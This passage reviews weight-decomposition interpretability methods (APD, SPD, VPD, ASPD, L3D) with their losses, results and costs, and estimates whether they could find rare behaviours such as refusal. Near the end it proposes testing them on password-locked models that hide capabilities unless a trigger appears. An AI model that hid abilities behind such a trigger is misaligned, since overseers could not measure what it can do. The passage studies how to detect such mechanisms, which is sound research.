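- faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ* and ΣP_c
- minimality: D(f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)))
- simplicity: Σ σᵃ, over the singular values σ of the active components' matrices, with a between 0 and 1

D measures the difference between two outputs, and κ(x) is the sum of the few components that matter most on input x. The simplicity loss favours low-rank components. Each training step works as follows:

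1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up the components with the largest contributions, on average k per input, to get κ(x).
3. Run the network again with κ(x) as its weights and compare the two outputs.
4. Adjust the components to reduce the three losses.

The researchers tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But every component is as large as the whole network, so ten thousand components for a model with 67 million weights would contain 670 billion numbers. The user must also guess k, and a wrong guess can spoil the result.

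### Deleting parts at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces uvᵀ that take far less memory. SPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it avoids the assumption that may have limited the local interaction basis.

Small trained networks replace the guess at k. For each piece c and input x, they predict an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

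m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The objective is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ |g_c(x)|ᵃ

L_random is the change in the output when SPD shrinks pieces throughout the network, and L_layer is the change when it shrinks pieces in one layer at a time. The last term adds a penalty for every piece that SPD marks as important (a can be any positive number). To keep the total low, the importance networks must give low values to every piece that is unnecessary for the given input.

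SPD recovered known mechanisms more accurately than APD. In four versions of a toy network that squeezes many features through a narrow layer, SPD's components pointed in the right directions to three decimal places and were within about 3% of the right size. APD's components were about 10% too small in the versions it was tried on. SPD also worked on a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, whereas APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

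### From toy networks to language models

Random deletions rarely include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the deletions that change the output most. The adversary can delete only what the method has marked as unimportant. They also added a penalty that rises slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use to discourage pieces that combine unrelated functions.

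The researchers applied this version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, with an average of 205 per token. Many had a clear role, and the researchers changed how the model completes emoticons by editing one of them by hand.

The reconstruction was far from exact. When the researchers kept only pieces with importance above zero, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original had reached after 12% of its training. The adversary changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of pieces rated unimportant strongly affect the output.

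VPD also seems to work poorly on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model four texts that activated a given piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
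| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

ASPD is their own method. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, not the output of the whole model, and ties each piece to a feature in the model's internal signals. With x as the matrix's input and y as its output, it minimises

‖y − Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c‖² + ‖R − R̂‖²

where g_c is 1 for active pieces and 0 for the rest, R is the model's internal signal, and R̂ is a reconstruction of R from the same active features. An average of 32 pieces are active per token. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and recovered parts of a well-studied mechanism that decides which of two names should complete a sentence. Deleting one pair of pieces largely suppressed the attention pattern that earlier research had linked to this task. This is the best evidence so far that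 such methods can recover a known mechanism in a real language model, though the researchers note that some pieces were broader than the mechanism they were looking for.

### Finding directions from slopes

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) splits up gradients instead of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey use it to look for weight directions that strongly affect the output on some inputs and hardly affect it on others (*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, 2025).

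The model's output on an input x differs from its output on another input by some divergence D. The gradient ∇D shows which weight changes would bring the two outputs closer together or push them further apart. (Comparing the model with itself would give a gradient of zero.) L3D learns a matrix V_in, which converts gradients into scores for a fixed number of directions, and a matrix V_out, whose columns are the directions. It minimises

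‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

where Λ keeps the largest scores and sets the others to zero. At each step, L3D pairs every input in a batch with a random other input, computes the gradients, keeps the top 10% of scores across the batch, rebuilds the gradients from them and updates both matrices to reduce the error.

| Model | What L3D found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy: 5 features squeezed into 2 dimensions | One direction per feature, almost exactly right | 19% |
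| Toy: 10 inputs mixed into 10 outputs | One direction per input | 6.4% |
| Toy: squares of 5 inputs | One direction per input | 32% |
| One attention block of an 8-million-weight story model | 100 directions, most of them interpretable | 40% |

In the toy networks, moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the outputs that depended on that direction. In a block of the story model, one direction affected the word predicted after "Once upon" and another affected the word predicted after "Thank". Nobody knows the true mechanisms of that block, so this is weaker evidence than the toy results.

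### A refusal in one text out of 10,000

None of the experiments described here tests for refusal or for knowledge suppressed by unlearning. Chrisman and colleagues suggest refusal as a future use, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention erasing biology knowledge only as a hypothetical example. But the methods' objectives and settings give some idea of what such tests would find.

Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a 30-token refusal. VPD trained on 25.6 million texts, which would include about 2,560 refusals. L3D trained on 10,000 short texts from the story dataset. These would include one refusal on average, with a 37% chance of none. In both cases, someone would have to add chat data that contains refusals.

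The rarity of refusals has little effect on whether VPD's objective favors marking the refusal piece as important. Failing to mark it raises the reconstruction loss only on refusals, and marking it adds a penalty only on refusals. Both terms are proportional to the frequency of refusals, p, so p largely cancels out. With VPD's settings, marking one piece as important throughout a 30-token refusal adds a total penalty of about 0.02. If deleting the piece changes the prediction of the first token by a KL divergence of 4, that clearly outweighs the penalty.

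L3D has no such cancellation. It doesn't penalize each use of a direction, but it has only 100 directions for all inputs. It would include a refusal direction only if that direction reduced the average error more than a direction for something common. Of the ten directions that Chrisman and colleagues show in detail, even the least used was active on 2.3% of inputs. More directions would help, but they would require more computing resources.

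VPD could still fail to find the piece. With 64 texts in each batch, about 156 training steps would pass between refusals, and training on other texts could change the piece in the meantime. The researchers also count a piece as unused if its average importance is below one in a million. The refusal piece would average about six in a million, so it would count as used, but it would fall below the threshold if refusals were ten times rarer.

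The failure would not show up in the usual score either. Getting that first token wrong in every refusal would add about 0.0000008 to the average divergence, while keeping only the important pieces already raises the loss by 0.23. Researchers would have to measure reconstruction on refusals separately, which again requires knowing what to look for.

Small weight changes hardly affect confident refusals, which is also a problem for methods that rely on gradients. APD, for example, could underestimate how much the refusal component contributes. SPD and VPD delete components, so they can detect a behaviour that survives small weight changes but not large ones.

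The main obstacle is probably the compute and memory these methods need. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance for VPD has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it explains. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so training this network alone took about twice as much compute as training the model. L3D needs a separate gradient for every input, so applying it to all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would produce 256 billion numbers for a batch of 32 inputs.

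Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by recovering only the components that process chosen inputs. One large component handles everything else. They used this method to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method would suit refusal, since researchers can easily write harmful requests, but it requires them to choose a subset of inputs, which recovering every component would not.

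Greenblatt and colleagues' smallest password-locked models would be a good test of the untargeted methods, since they are smaller than the model VPD has already decomposed. Researchers could put the password in one text out of 10,000, decompose the model without using their knowledge of the password, and check whether any piece responds to it.

### Rare behaviour or noise?

Some nearly flat directions are noise, and a method that treats every small effect as a mechanism would produce a useless explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how this could happen. In theory, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, but each inactive circuit then slightly disturbs the output. If 1,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random, the total is typically about 0.03. If an adversary deletes only the circuits that subtract, the total is about 0.5. An adversarial test would therefore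 make circuits that the input doesn't use look important.

When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same deletions on every input in a batch. Random disturbances differ from input to input, so one set of deletions can't exploit them all, but it can still expose a fault that affects many inputs. This also makes the test less sensitive to rare behaviour, because the adversary maximises the average change, and breaking refusal in one text out of 10,000 barely raises that average.

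An interpretability method can better separate noise from rare behaviour by looking at how a direction's effect varies across inputs. Suppose moving the weights along one direction changes the output on each of a million inputs by a KL divergence of 0.0005. Moving them along another changes it by 5 on 100 inputs and has no effect on the rest. Both averages are 0.0005, but the largest effects differ by a factor of 10,000. A researcher would need to sample about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those 100.

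A few large effects could still be accidental, especially after a search through thousands of directions. A decomposition can also produce a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output without reflecting anything in the network. VPD's deletions guard against this, because such components would interfere with one another when several are present. For a rare behaviour, researchers should also test new inputs that resemble the affected ones. If the direction controls refusal, moving the weights along it should change the model's replies to harmful requests not used in the search, and random weight changes of the same size should not.
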